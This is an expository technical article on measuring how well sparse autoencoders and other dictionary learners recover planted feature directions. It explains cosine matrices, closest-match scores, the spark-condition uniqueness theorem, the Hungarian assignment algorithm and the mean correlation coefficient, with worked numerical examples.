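# One-to-one matching and permutation-invariant distances for learned dictionaries

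## Dictionaries, planted features and scores based on the closest match

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few building blocks from a larger stock. The stock is the *dictionary*: a set of unit-length directions whose sparse weighted sums approximate the data. In symbols, each data point $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, comes out as

$$x \approx A f = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_d a_d,$$

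where the columns $a_1, \dots, a_d$ of the matrix $A$ are the directions and the code $f$ is zero in all but a few places. A code with at most $k$ non-zero entries is $k$-sparse. A dictionary may hold more directions than the data have dimensions ($d > n$), which makes it overcomplete. Principal component analysis, by contrast, stops at $n$ directions.

Neuroscientists have long applied the method to natural images and sounds. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, have applied it to the internal activations of language models. Many of them suspect that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with a direction for each feature and only a few features active at a time. If this superposition hypothesis is right, a dictionary learner has a chance of finding those directions.

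To test whether a learned dictionary has found the true features, we compare it with the true dictionary or, if nobody knows the true one, compare two dictionaries from separate training runs. The comparison takes some care because the directions in a dictionary have no particular order and often no particular sign or length. Scores that ignore these arbitrary differences come from optimal matching, independent component analysis (a method for separating mixed signals into their sources) and the theory of sparse coding. The simplest score in use compares each direction with its closest counterpart in the other dictionary, and the other scores are easiest to understand as attempts to fix its weaknesses.

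### The sparse autoencoder

In interpretability the usual dictionary learner is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a few active hidden units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

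Here $\sigma$ is ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) or a variant of it, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. Each hidden unit is called a *latent*. Its encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, governs when it fires, and when it fires it adds its decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The decoder columns form the SAE's dictionary, so a *learned direction* normally means one of these columns.

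Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that are not sparse. The classic penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in $f$. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep the $k$ largest hidden values for each input and set the rest to zero. Neither loss has a term for the directions that generated the data. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will recover those directions, but for a language model they have no list of true directions to compare with the learned ones.

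### Planted directions

So they make data for which they do have the list. An early example is Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture's researchers sampled directions at random from a sphere, twice as many as there were dimensions, and built each data point by adding up a few of them with random positive strengths. Some directions fired more often than others, and some tended to fire together. The researchers then trained an SAE on the data points without giving it the directions. A direction that an experimenter plants is a *true direction*, and experimenters measure recovery by comparing the decoder columns with the true directions.

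The set-ups differ in difficulty. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, planted 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with 3 active in each of 50,000 samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 in 768 dimensions and added correlations and a hierarchy, in which a "child" feature can fire only if its "parent" does. They describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data made of sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may not have that structure. An SAE that passes may still fail on real activations.

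Recovery needs its own score because an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the planted directions. The Conjecture researchers noticed that, with too small an L1 penalty, their SAEs reached a low reconstruction loss but recovered the planted directions poorly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a starker gap with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions fired far more often than others, three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the data.

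### Order, sign and scale

Subtracting one dictionary matrix from another and measuring the difference fails as a score because a dictionary matrix contains arbitrary choices, such as the order of its latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) show this with a shuffled SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Permuting the latents, moving each one's encoder row and decoder column together, leaves the SAE's function and features unchanged, though its weights may look very different.

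Length is arbitrary too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, put both freedoms into one line. For any permutation matrix $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $D$,

$$A f = (A D^{-1} P^{\top})(P D f).$$

The right-hand side gives the same data with a different dictionary and a different, equally sparse code. In an SAE with ReLU, multiplying a latent's activation by a positive number and dividing its decoder column by the same number likewise leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Standard training recipes prevent this rescaling by holding decoder columns at unit length.

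Sign is less clear-cut. The entries of $D$ may be negative. In classical sparse coding the coefficients may be too, so a direction and its reverse are interchangeable. ReLU and TopK codes, however, normally have no negative entries, so a latent that points along $-a$ can only subtract $a$ from a reconstruction. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, discuss a consequence that earlier work had observed, which is that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and a separate latent close to its opposite. Most scores in this literature ignore sign, which is right for data with coefficients of both signs but otherwise makes them somewhat too high.

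Plain subtraction can score a correct dictionary worse than a useless one. Suppose the true dictionary is the three coordinate directions $e_1, e_2, e_3$, and distance is measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. A learner that returns $e_2, e_3, e_1$ has found all three directions, but each column is at a squared distance of 2 from the true column in its position, so the total distance is $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. A learner that returns three copies of the diagonal $(0.577, 0.577, 0.577)$ has found none of them, but its distance is only 1.59. Returning $-e_1, -e_2, -e_3$ gives $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, the largest distance possible for three unit-length columns.

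The natural fix is to reorder the columns first. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) does this before plotting the cosines between latents and true features, because it makes the plots easier to read without loss of generality. Reordering is harmless in a plot, but computing a score requires deciding which latent belongs to which true direction, and this may be far from obvious when recovery is imperfect.

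### When sparse data fix everything else

A score that removes only order, sign and scale is too strict if the dictionary has further ambiguities. Without sparsity it does, because for any invertible matrix $R$, the dictionary $AR$ with codes $R^{-1}f$ fits the data as well as $A$ with $f$. Sparsity rules out most choices of $R$, since $R^{-1}f$ is generally not sparse. A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from Hillar and Sommer gives conditions under which sparsity rules out every $R$ except those that only change the order, sign and scale of the dictionary's columns.

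The theorem assumes the *spark condition*. A dictionary $A$ satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if $Af = Af'$ implies $f = f'$ for all $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$, so two different codes never produce the same data point. The condition holds exactly when the spark of $A$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, is greater than $2k$. If two different $k$-sparse codes give the same point, their difference has at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $A$ sends it to zero, so the corresponding columns are dependent. Conversely, splitting the terms of a dependence among at most $2k$ columns between the two sides of an equation, with at most $k$ on each side, gives two different $k$-sparse codes for the same point. A dictionary that contains $e_1$, $e_2$ and the direction halfway between them fails at $k = 2$, because the halfway direction has one code that uses only itself and another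 that uses $e_1$ and $e_2$.

The spark of a matrix with $n$ rows is at most $n + 1$, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes, so the condition can hold only if $2k \le n$. Random dictionaries usually satisfy it when the codes are sparse enough. The condition is difficult to confirm for a particular large dictionary because computing the spark is NP-hard. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives this as the reason practitioners use weaker surrogates instead.

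In Song and colleagues' version, the theorem fixes $k$ and asserts that there is a finite set of $k$-sparse codes $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with the following property. Let $A$ and $A'$ be dictionaries of the same size that both satisfy the spark condition. If $A$ with codes $F = [f_1, \dots, f_N]$ and $A'$ with some other $k$-sparse codes $F'$ reproduce the same data exactly, then

$$A' = A P D, \qquad F' = D^{-1} P^{\top} F$$

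for some permutation $P$ and invertible diagonal $D$. The two solutions differ in order, sign and scale and in nothing else. Hillar and Sommer's original is a little stronger, in that only the dictionary that generated the data has to satisfy the condition.

In their proof for $k = 1$, every data point is a multiple of a single true direction. Suppose the data include one point for each true direction. Any dictionary that reproduces these points with 1-sparse codes must have a column on the line of each. One column could serve two true directions only if they were parallel, which the spark condition forbids, so the pairing between true directions and learned columns is one-to-one. For larger $k$, the proof needs harder combinatorics but ends in the same kind of pairing.

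With 16 directions and $k = 3$, there are 560 possible sets of active directions. Hillar and Sommer show that four random samples from each set, 2,240 in all, are enough to determine the dictionary with probability one, as long as the true dictionary meets the spark condition. The number of sets is much larger at realistic sizes. Nelson and colleagues train SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, which allows more than $10^{96}$ active sets, and they train on 512 million tokens. The theorem's sample sizes are sufficient but perhaps far larger than necessary, so a smaller dataset may still determine its dictionary, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

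Some datasets clearly do not. In the plainest case, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), two features always occur together, and no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ always fire together and at equal strength, one latent halfway between them reconstructs their sum perfectly with one active unit, where the true dictionary needs two. A learned direction that lies between two or more true ones is called a *merged direction*.

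The theorem also assumes an exact fit. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) relaxes this assumption and shows that, under similar conditions, small errors in the fit lead to small errors in the dictionary and the codes. Song and colleagues try to derive the spark condition from training. They prove that a TopK SAE satisfies this condition if the SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly and if every possible $k$-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training input. The algebra is sound, but a finite dataset can never meet the second requirement because there are infinitely many such codes. Song and colleagues suggest diverse training data as an approximation.

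Another difficulty is that the encoder in their proof outputs inner products between the input and the decoder columns. For the input $s a_i + t a_j$, the coefficient it returns for $a_i$ is $s + t \langle a_i, a_j \rangle$. This equals $s$ for every $t$ only if the two columns are orthogonal, which cannot be true of every pair in an overcomplete dictionary. The result is better read as a description of conditions under which two SAEs would agree than as evidence that trained SAEs meet them.

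None of this shows whether gradient descent finds the exact solution. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss is non-convex and has many local optima. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a proof that the training problem has solutions with zero reconstruction loss that do not recover the interpretable features. Where such solutions exist, one of the uniqueness theorem's assumptions must have failed. Nelson and colleagues worry that the encoder, a single linear layer followed by a sparsifying step, may be too simple to compute the right sparse codes even when the dictionary is correct. The theorem does show that if two dictionaries are both correct and the data are rich enough, they match column for column up to order, sign and scale, so a score may fairly count any other difference as an error.

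### The cosine matrix and the closest match

Nearly all the scores start from the same table. The *cosine matrix* $C$ has a row for each true direction $t_i$ and a column for each learned direction $w_j$, and its entries are absolute cosine similarities:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{|\langle t_i, w_j \rangle|}{\|t_i\|\,\|w_j\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths removes scale, and taking the absolute value removes sign. The arrangement of the rows and columns still depends on order, and each score handles this differently.

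A *closest-match score* takes the largest entry in each row, or in each column, and averages. With $d$ true directions and $d'$ learned ones, the two versions are

$$\text{true to learned: } \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} \max_j C_{ij}, \qquad \text{learned to true: } \frac{1}{d'}\sum_{j} \max_i C_{ij}.$$

A maximum does not depend on the order of the entries, so neither does the score. The Conjecture researchers used the true-to-learned version, which they called mean max cosine similarity, and cited the permutation problem as their reason. Korznikov and colleagues take the same row-wise maximum but keep the sign of the cosine. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) takes the maximum column-wise, using the best true match for each SAE neuron. The choice matters because the two versions average over different sets of maxima. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes that comparing an SAE of 768 latents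 with one of 1,536 yields 768 maxima in one direction only.

For a running example, suppose an experimenter plants $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ in three dimensions and a learner returns

$$w_1 = (0.707,\ 0.707,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (0,\ 0,\ -1), \qquad w_3 = (0,\ 0.28,\ 0.96).$$

The first is a merged direction, halfway between $e_1$ and $e_2$. The second is $e_3$ with its sign reversed. The third is close to $e_3$ again, about 16 degrees away and tilted towards $e_2$, which makes it a near *duplicate*, a learned direction that repeats one already learned. The cosine matrix is

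| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| $e_2$ | 0.707 | 0 | 0.28 |
| $e_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.96 |

The row maxima are 0.707, 0.707 and 1, so the closest-match score from true to learned is $2.414 / 3 \approx 0.80$. The column maxima are 0.707, 1 and 0.96, so the score from learned to true is $2.667 / 3 \approx 0.89$. With signed cosines the two scores would be 0.79 and 0.56, because $w_2$ would no longer match any true feature. The example uses absolute values because it assumes coefficients of both signs.

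Scores of 0.80 and 0.89 are high for a dictionary that contains only one of the three planted directions. They are high because both versions allow repeated matches. $e_1$ and $e_2$ both match $w_1$ and score 0.707 each, while $w_2$ and $w_3$ both match $e_3$. The assignment score uses each direction in only one pair.

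## Finding the best one-to-one matching

A *one-to-one matching* is a pairing in which no direction of either dictionary appears twice. There are $d!$ full matchings between two dictionaries with $d$ directions each. That is 6 in the running example and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ for the 16 directions that Song and colleagues planted. There are too many to try at realistic sizes, but the same problem arises in assigning staff to jobs, and operations researchers have had a fast exact method for it since the 1950s.

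### The assignment problem

Kuhn, in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (1955), starts from a table of scores for $n$ persons on $n$ jobs and looks for the assignment with the largest total. For dictionaries, the rows are true directions, the columns are learned directions, and the table is the cosine matrix $C$. Let $X_{ij}$ be 1 if the matching pairs $t_i$ with $w_j$ and 0 if it does not. The linear assignment problem is then the integer program

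$$\max_X \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} X_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j X_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_i X_{ij} = 1, \quad X_{ij} \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints leave exactly one 1 in each row and each column, so $X$ is a permutation matrix.

Integer programs are hard in general, but this one is easy because we can drop the whole-number requirement and require only that $X_{ij} \ge 0$. A solution may then split a true direction between several learned ones, for example half to $w_1$ and half to $w_3$, but this never beats the best permutation. This follows from a theorem usually named after Garrett Birkhoff, although Kuhn (2012), in *A tale of three eras*, finds it implicit in earlier work by the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig. Every non-negative matrix whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of permutation matrices. The total for $X$ is therefore the same weighted average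 of the totals for those permutations, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose $X$ has an entry strictly between 0 and 1. Its row sums to 1, so the row has another such entry. That entry's column must also have another, and so on, until the trail closes into a loop. Adding a small amount to alternate entries of the loop and subtracting it from the loop's other entries keeps every row and column sum at 1, and so does swapping the additions and subtractions. $X$ is the midpoint of the two resulting matrices, so it is not a corner of the feasible region. Therefore only permutation matrices can be corners, and every point of a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of its corners.

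Like every linear program, the relaxed problem has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions bound it from above. Give each row a price $u_i$ and each column a price $v_j$, and solve

$$\min_{u, v} \sum_i u_i + \sum_j v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i + v_j \ge C_{ij} \text{ for all } i, j.$$

A full matching uses each row and each column once, so adding up the constraints for its pairs shows that its total cosine is at most the sum of any valid set of dual variables. If the two totals are equal, both the matching and the dual variables are optimal. Anyone can check this certificate with some additions and one pass through the table, without trusting the program that produced it.

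The dual also implies that, for dictionaries of equal size, the mean cosine of the best matching cannot exceed the closest-match score in either direction. Setting each row's dual variable to its largest cosine and each column's to zero satisfies the dual constraints. The variables then sum to $d$ times the closest-match score from true to learned, and this sum is an upper bound on the total cosine of any matching. Setting each column's variable to its largest cosine and each row's to zero gives the bound for the score from learned to true.

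### The Hungarian algorithm

Kuhn's method builds the matching and the prices together. He named it after Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry because its two main steps came from their results. Kuhn recalls that in 1953 he found a footnote about Egerváry in Kőnig's book on graph theory and spent two weeks teaching himself enough Hungarian to translate the paper it cited. In 2005 François Ollivier discovered that Carl Jacobi, who died in 1851, had left essentially the same algorithm among his papers.

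The algorithm works on a table of slacks, $s_{ij} = u_i + v_j - C_{ij}$. The dual variables $u_i$ and $v_j$ are feasible when no slack is negative, and a slack is zero when $u_i + v_j$ equals the pair's cosine, $C_{ij}$. If the variables are feasible, a full matching made only of zero-slack pairs has a total cosine equal to their sum. No matching can exceed that sum, so the algorithm adjusts the variables to create enough zeros to form such a matching.

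1. Set each row's price to the largest cosine in the row and each column's price to zero. Every row of slacks now contains a zero.
2. In any column without a zero, lower the column's price by the smallest slack in that column.
3. Choose as many zeros as possible with no two in the same row or column. If there are $n$ of them, they are the best matching.
4. Otherwise, cover all the zeros with fewer than $n$ lines, each a whole row or a whole column. Let $\delta$ be the smallest slack that no line covers. Lower the price of every uncovered row by $\delta$, raise the price of every covered column by $\delta$, and return to step 3.

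Textbooks call the first two steps row and column reduction, and often state them for a table of costs such as $1 - C_{ij}$, which gives the same matching. Step 4 relies on Kőnig's theorem, by which the largest number of zeros with no two in the same line (row or column) equals the smallest number of lines that cover all the zeros. If step 3 finds fewer than $n$ such zeros, fewer than $n$ lines can cover every zero in the table.

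The price change keeps the prices valid, because it lowers only the uncovered slacks, which were all at least $\delta$. It also lowers the bound, because with $r$ covered rows and $s$ covered columns, the sum of the prices changes by $-\delta(n - r) + \delta s = -\delta(n - r - s)$, which is negative. In a four-by-four example from Kuhn, the prices add up to 28 after the reductions, then to 26, and then to 25, which is the total of the best assignment.

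In the running example, step 1 gives $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ the prices 0.707, 0.707 and 1. The column of $w_3$ still has no zero. Its smallest slack is 0.04, in the row of $e_3$, so step 2 sets the price of $w_3$ to $-0.04$. The slacks are now:

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| $e_2$ | 0 | 0.707 | 0.387 |
| $e_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only zero for $e_1$ and for $e_2$ is at $w_1$, so step 3 can choose just two zeros. The column of $w_1$ and the row of $e_3$ cover every zero, and the smallest uncovered slack is 0.387, at $e_2$ and $w_3$. Step 4 lowers the prices of $e_1$ and $e_2$ to 0.32 and raises that of $w_1$ to 0.387. This creates a zero at $e_2$ and $w_3$, so every pair in the matching $e_1$–$w_1$, $e_2$–$w_3$, $e_3$–$w_2$ is now at a zero. Its cosines add up to $0.707 + 0.28 + 1 = 1.987$. The prices add up to the same total, $0.32 + 0.32 + 1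 + 0.387 + 0 - 0.04 = 1.987$, so no other matching can do better.

With only six matchings, we can also check by hand:

| Partners of $e_1, e_2, e_3$ | Total cosine | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_3, w_2$ | 1.987 | 0.66 |
| $w_3, w_1, w_2$ | 1.707 | 0.57 |
| $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | 1.667 | 0.56 |
| $w_2, w_1, w_3$ | 1.667 | 0.56 |
| $w_2, w_3, w_1$ | 0.280 | 0.09 |
| $w_3, w_2, w_1$ | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The assignment score is therefore 0.66, compared with closest-match scores of 0.80 and 0.89. The merged direction $w_1$ can be matched to $e_1$ or $e_2$, but not both, and the best remaining match for $e_2$ has a cosine of only 0.28.

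Step 3 is easy to do by eye in a small table, but a computer needs a procedure, usually a search for augmenting paths. Chewi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Matching Observations to Distributions*, describe these as paths that start and end at unmatched directions and alternate between unmatched and matched pairs, using only zeros. Suppose the algorithm had already paired $e_1$ with $w_1$ and $e_3$ with $w_3$, which the zeros in the table also permit. After the table is adjusted, $e_2$ and $w_2$ are still unmatched, but the pair $e_2$–$w_2$ is not a zero. The path $e_2$–$w_3$–$e_3$–$w_2$ gives the matching one more pair by replacing $e_3$–$w_3$ with $e_2$–$w_3$ and $e_3$–$w_2$. If no augmenting path exists, the lines for step 4 are the rows the search did not reach and the columns it did.

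Kuhn proved in 1955 that the method terminates when the scores are whole numbers, because each price change then lowers the total by at least one. His proof does not cover cosines, which are not whole numbers, but James Munkres showed in 1957 that the running time is polynomial whatever the entries are, according to CP-Algorithms' *Hungarian algorithm* page. The usual bound is cubic. Each price change lets the search reach at least one more column, so at most $n$ changes come before the next augmenting path. With careful bookkeeping, each path takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, and the algorithm needs at most $n$ paths. Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give the bound as $O(n(m + n \log n))$ for $m$ candidate pairs, which is $O(n^3)$ for a full table with $m = n^2$.

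### The assignment score and its origin

SAE papers usually call the assignment score the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. (Matthews' correlation coefficient, a statistic for classifiers, has the same initials and nothing to do with it.) Song and colleagues define it for dictionaries $A$ and $B$ of any two sizes $d_A$ and $d_B$. With $n = \min(d_A, d_B)$,

$$\text{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j \rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|},$$

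where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings with $n$ pairs. They call the score GT-MCC when one dictionary is the planted ground truth and PW-MCC, for pairwise, when both come from training. The Hungarian algorithm needs a square table, but padding the shorter side with rows or columns of zeros makes it square without changing the best total. Division by the smaller size means that unmatched directions in the larger dictionary cost nothing, so a paper should always report both sizes.

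The word "correlation" is left over from independent component analysis (ICA). Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix that mixes the sources with an arbitrary smooth function, often a neural network. This function has no columns to compare with the truth, so researchers compare the recovered signals instead. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) computes the correlation over the data between every component of one representation and every component of the other, solves the assignment problem and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. It uses this score to compare recovered variables with true ones on synthetic data with five known latent variables, and to compare models trained from 20 random initialisations on image datasets. SAE researchers later adopted both uses.

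In the image experiments, they choose the matching on half of the test data and compute the score on the other half. This is sensible because the best of many matchings will partly fit noise in the correlations. They also describe the score as invariant to transformations of single components, but this is true only of linear ones. Their illustration compares $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(x_2^2, x_1^2)$ and treats the two as perfectly correlated after reordering. The correlation between $x$ and $x^2$ is about 0.97 if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and exactly zero if $x$ is normal with mean zero. In the normal case, a model could recover the square of a variable perfectly and still score zero on that variable.

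An SAE has a linear decoder, so each latent has a direction as well as a signal. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) brought the score to SAEs. They applied it to the codes to measure the encoder and to the dictionary vectors to measure the decoder, using the Pearson correlation in both cases. For codes this is the ICA score again, but for dictionary vectors it differs from the cosine, because Pearson's formula first subtracts the mean of each vector's entries. The directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ have a cosine of 0, but their correlation is $-1/(n-1)$ in $n$ dimensions, or $-0.5$ in three. The difference hardly matters at 768 dimensions, but it can reach 0.14 for a pair of orthogonal directions in the 8-dimensional test data that O'Neill and colleagues use. The correlation also changes if we rotate both dictionaries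 together, even though the rotation should make no difference. Song and colleagues, who credit the ICA literature for the metric, keep the name but use cosines of decoder columns. From here on, "assignment score" means this cosine version.

### Why greedy matching is not enough

A simpler way to get a one-to-one matching is to take the largest entry in the table, delete its row and column, and repeat. Chevallier, Barthélemy and Atif, in *On the Need for Metrics in Dictionary Learning Assessment* (2014), give this as the standard algorithm for the *detection rate*, the percentage of true directions whose partner has a cosine above some threshold, commonly 0.99. They also give a three-by-three table on which it fails, with dashes for cosines below 0.99:

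| | $\hat\varphi_1$ | $\hat\varphi_2$ | $\hat\varphi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | 0.998 | 0.996 | – |
| $\varphi_2$ | 0.997 | – | – |
| $\varphi_3$ | – | – | 0.995 |

The greedy method first pairs $\varphi_1$ with $\hat\varphi_1$ because their entry, 0.998, is the largest. It then pairs $\varphi_3$ with $\hat\varphi_3$, which leaves $\varphi_2$ with $\hat\varphi_2$. The entry for that last pair is below the threshold, so the detection rate is 66%. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs $\varphi_1$ with $\hat\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_2$ with $\hat\varphi_1$ because this matching has a larger total. The entry for $\varphi_1$ is 0.002 lower, but all three are detected, for a rate of 100%.

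The table is a little contrived, because the true directions $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ can both have cosines that high with $\hat\varphi_1$ only if they are within about 8 degrees of each other, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never that close. Greedy matching loses more when directions are only half learned. Suppose the cosines are 0.71 for $t_1$ and $w_1$, 0.70 for $t_1$ and $w_2$, 0.70 for $t_2$ and $w_1$, and 0 for $t_2$ and $w_2$. Greedy matching takes the 0.71 and then the 0, for a mean of 0.355, while the best matching takes the two 0.70s, for a mean of 0.70. Greedy matching can't do much worse than this. Its total is always at least half of the best total, because each pair it takes rules out at most two pairs of the best matching, neither with a larger cosine.

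Ties are another problem for the greedy method. In the running example, it first matches $e_3$ with $w_2$, then must match $w_1$ with either $e_1$ or $e_2$, which tie at 0.707. One choice leads to the optimal score of 0.66 and the other to 0.57, so the result may depend on the order in which the program stores the directions, which the score is meant to ignore. O'Neill and colleagues allow a greedy approximation when the dictionaries differ in size, but padding the table with zeros makes that unnecessary.

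The matching with the largest total cosine does not always have the most pairs above the detection threshold. For example, if one matching of two directions has cosines of 1 and 0.985 and the other has 0.991 twice, the first has the larger total but only one detection at a threshold of 0.99, while the second has two. To maximise detections, we can replace each cosine with 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, then solve the assignment problem for that table. This is the "simple assignment problem" at the start of Kuhn's paper, where a person is either qualified for a job or not.

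### Decoder, encoder or activations

The algorithm accepts any table of similarities, so the user has to choose what to compare. For an SAE, this can be the decoder columns, the encoder rows or the activations, which are how strongly each latent fired on particular data. These choices can give different scores for the same SAE.

The decoder is the right choice for comparison with planted directions, because even a perfect encoder need not point along them. Each encoder row has to tilt away from the other directions to avoid picking up their contributions. Take the two true directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with non-negative coefficients. To read off the coefficient of $a_1$ exactly, an encoder row must give 1 on $a_1$ and 0 on $a_2$, so it must be $(1, -0.75)$, whose cosine with $a_1$ is 0.8. The row for $a_2$ is $(0, 1.25)$, whose cosine with $a_2$ is also 0.8. An SAE with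 these rows and the correct decoder makes no errors, yet its decoder scores 1 and its encoder scores 0.8.

This objection does not apply when comparing two trained SAEs, since both encoders' directions would shift in the same way if they had learned the same features. Paulo and Belrose solve the assignment problem twice for each pair of SAEs, once with encoder rows and once with decoder columns. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. A chance partner is less likely to pass this test than one based on either matching alone.

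Comparing activations makes the score depend on the data. Two latents with orthogonal decoder columns have perfectly correlated activations if the features they detect always occur together at proportional strengths, so a high score on activations does not prove that an SAE has the right directions. A correct dictionary can also come with a poor encoder, which shows up only in the codes, so O'Neill and colleagues report both. For latents that never fire, the correlation is undefined because their activations are constant. Their decoder columns can still be compared and normally have a low cosine with everything, which seems the fairer outcome. Any of these choices can change the score, so a reported MCC means little unless the paper states which one it used.

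### Absolute or signed cosines

Chevallier and colleagues take absolute values because, they say, classical dictionary learning does not constrain the directions to be positive. The relevant constraint is on the coefficients, though, since the sign of a direction is arbitrary only if its coefficients can be negative. Song and colleagues allow negative coefficients in their synthetic experiments, where they draw them from a normal distribution, and in their proof, where the encoder keeps signed values.

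For an SAE whose activations are never negative, the matching should use signed cosines. If a feature only ever adds $a$ to the data, a latent along $-a$ is a real error, however close to 1 the absolute cosine is. In the running example, the signed entry for $e_3$ and $w_2$ is $-1$. The previous best matching now totals $0.707 + 0.28 - 1 = -0.013$, and the best signed matching instead pairs $e_3$ with its near duplicate $w_3$, for a total of 1.667 and a score of 0.56. Because the signs can change which pairs are matched, the choice between signed and absolute cosines has to come before the matching. Solving the problem with absolute values and restoring the signs afterwards would give this dictionary a score of almost exactly zero instead of 0.56.

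The signed problem also has two best matchings, one pairing $w_1$ with $e_1$ and the other pairing it with $e_2$. A researcher who wants to say which latent learned which feature, and not only how well the dictionaries agree, should therefore check whether another matching comes close to the best total.

Neither convention is ideal when the features can take both signs but the SAE's activations cannot. The SAE then needs two latents for each feature, one along $a$ and one along $-a$. A one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with the feature, so the other is left unmatched or matched to the wrong feature, even though both are useful.

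### Computing cost

Memory is usually the first obstacle. Paulo and Belrose's largest SAE has 131,072 latents. A full cosine matrix for two such dictionaries has $131{,}072^2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10}$ entries, or about 69 GB as 32-bit numbers. Halving the precision halves the memory but creates some artificial ties. Computing the entries is comparatively fast because it is a single matrix multiplication, which graphics processors are built to do.

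Going from 32,768 latents to 131,072 multiplies the memory for the matrix by 16 and the cubic bound on running time by 64. Paulo and Belrose showed that the smaller size is manageable by running the Hungarian algorithm on all 36 pairs of nine SAEs, at about 4.3 GB per matrix. The bound also overstates the time needed for dictionaries that mostly agree. If most rows have their largest cosine in different columns, the reductions in steps 1 and 2 already supply most of the matching, and the slow search only has to match the rest.

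Other solvers give up a little accuracy for speed. Khemakhem and colleagues mention the auction algorithm, which also uses prices. It repeatedly takes an unmatched row, gives it the column with the largest cosine minus price, and displaces any row that held that column. The column's price then rises by the gap between the row's best and second-best options, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. In the running example, if $e_2$ gets $w_1$ first, $e_1$ displaces it, because $e_2$ has an alternative worth 0.28 in $w_3$, while $e_1$ has no alternative worth anything. The final total is within $n\varepsilon$ of the best, so the assignment score is within $\varepsilon$, and a tolerance of 0.0005 is small enough for a score that papers report to two decimals. Cost-scaling methods like those Goldberg and Kennedy study start with a coarse tolerance and tighten it in stages until the answer is exact.

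Another way to reduce the running time is to leave out most of the table. Chewi and colleagues prove that a random selection of pairs is enough, with high probability, for a related problem in which many observations must be assigned to a few sources. By keeping on the order of $\log n$ random pairs between each observation and each source, they cut the running time from roughly $n^3$ to roughly $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of observations per source. Their proof depends on each source appearing in the table as $n$ identical copies, so that an observation can be matched to any of them. Learned directions have no such copies, and a random selection from a cosine matrix would almost certainly discard most of the pairs in the best matching.

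For dictionaries, it makes more sense to keep only the largest cosines in each row, say the top 32, and to leave a direction unmatched with a score of zero if no partner is available. At 131,072 latents, the shortened table takes about 34 MB, including column numbers. The number of entries to keep is a matter of judgement. Keeping one per row would fail in the running example because $e_1$ and $e_2$ would both have only $w_1$ as a possible match, but keeping two is enough.

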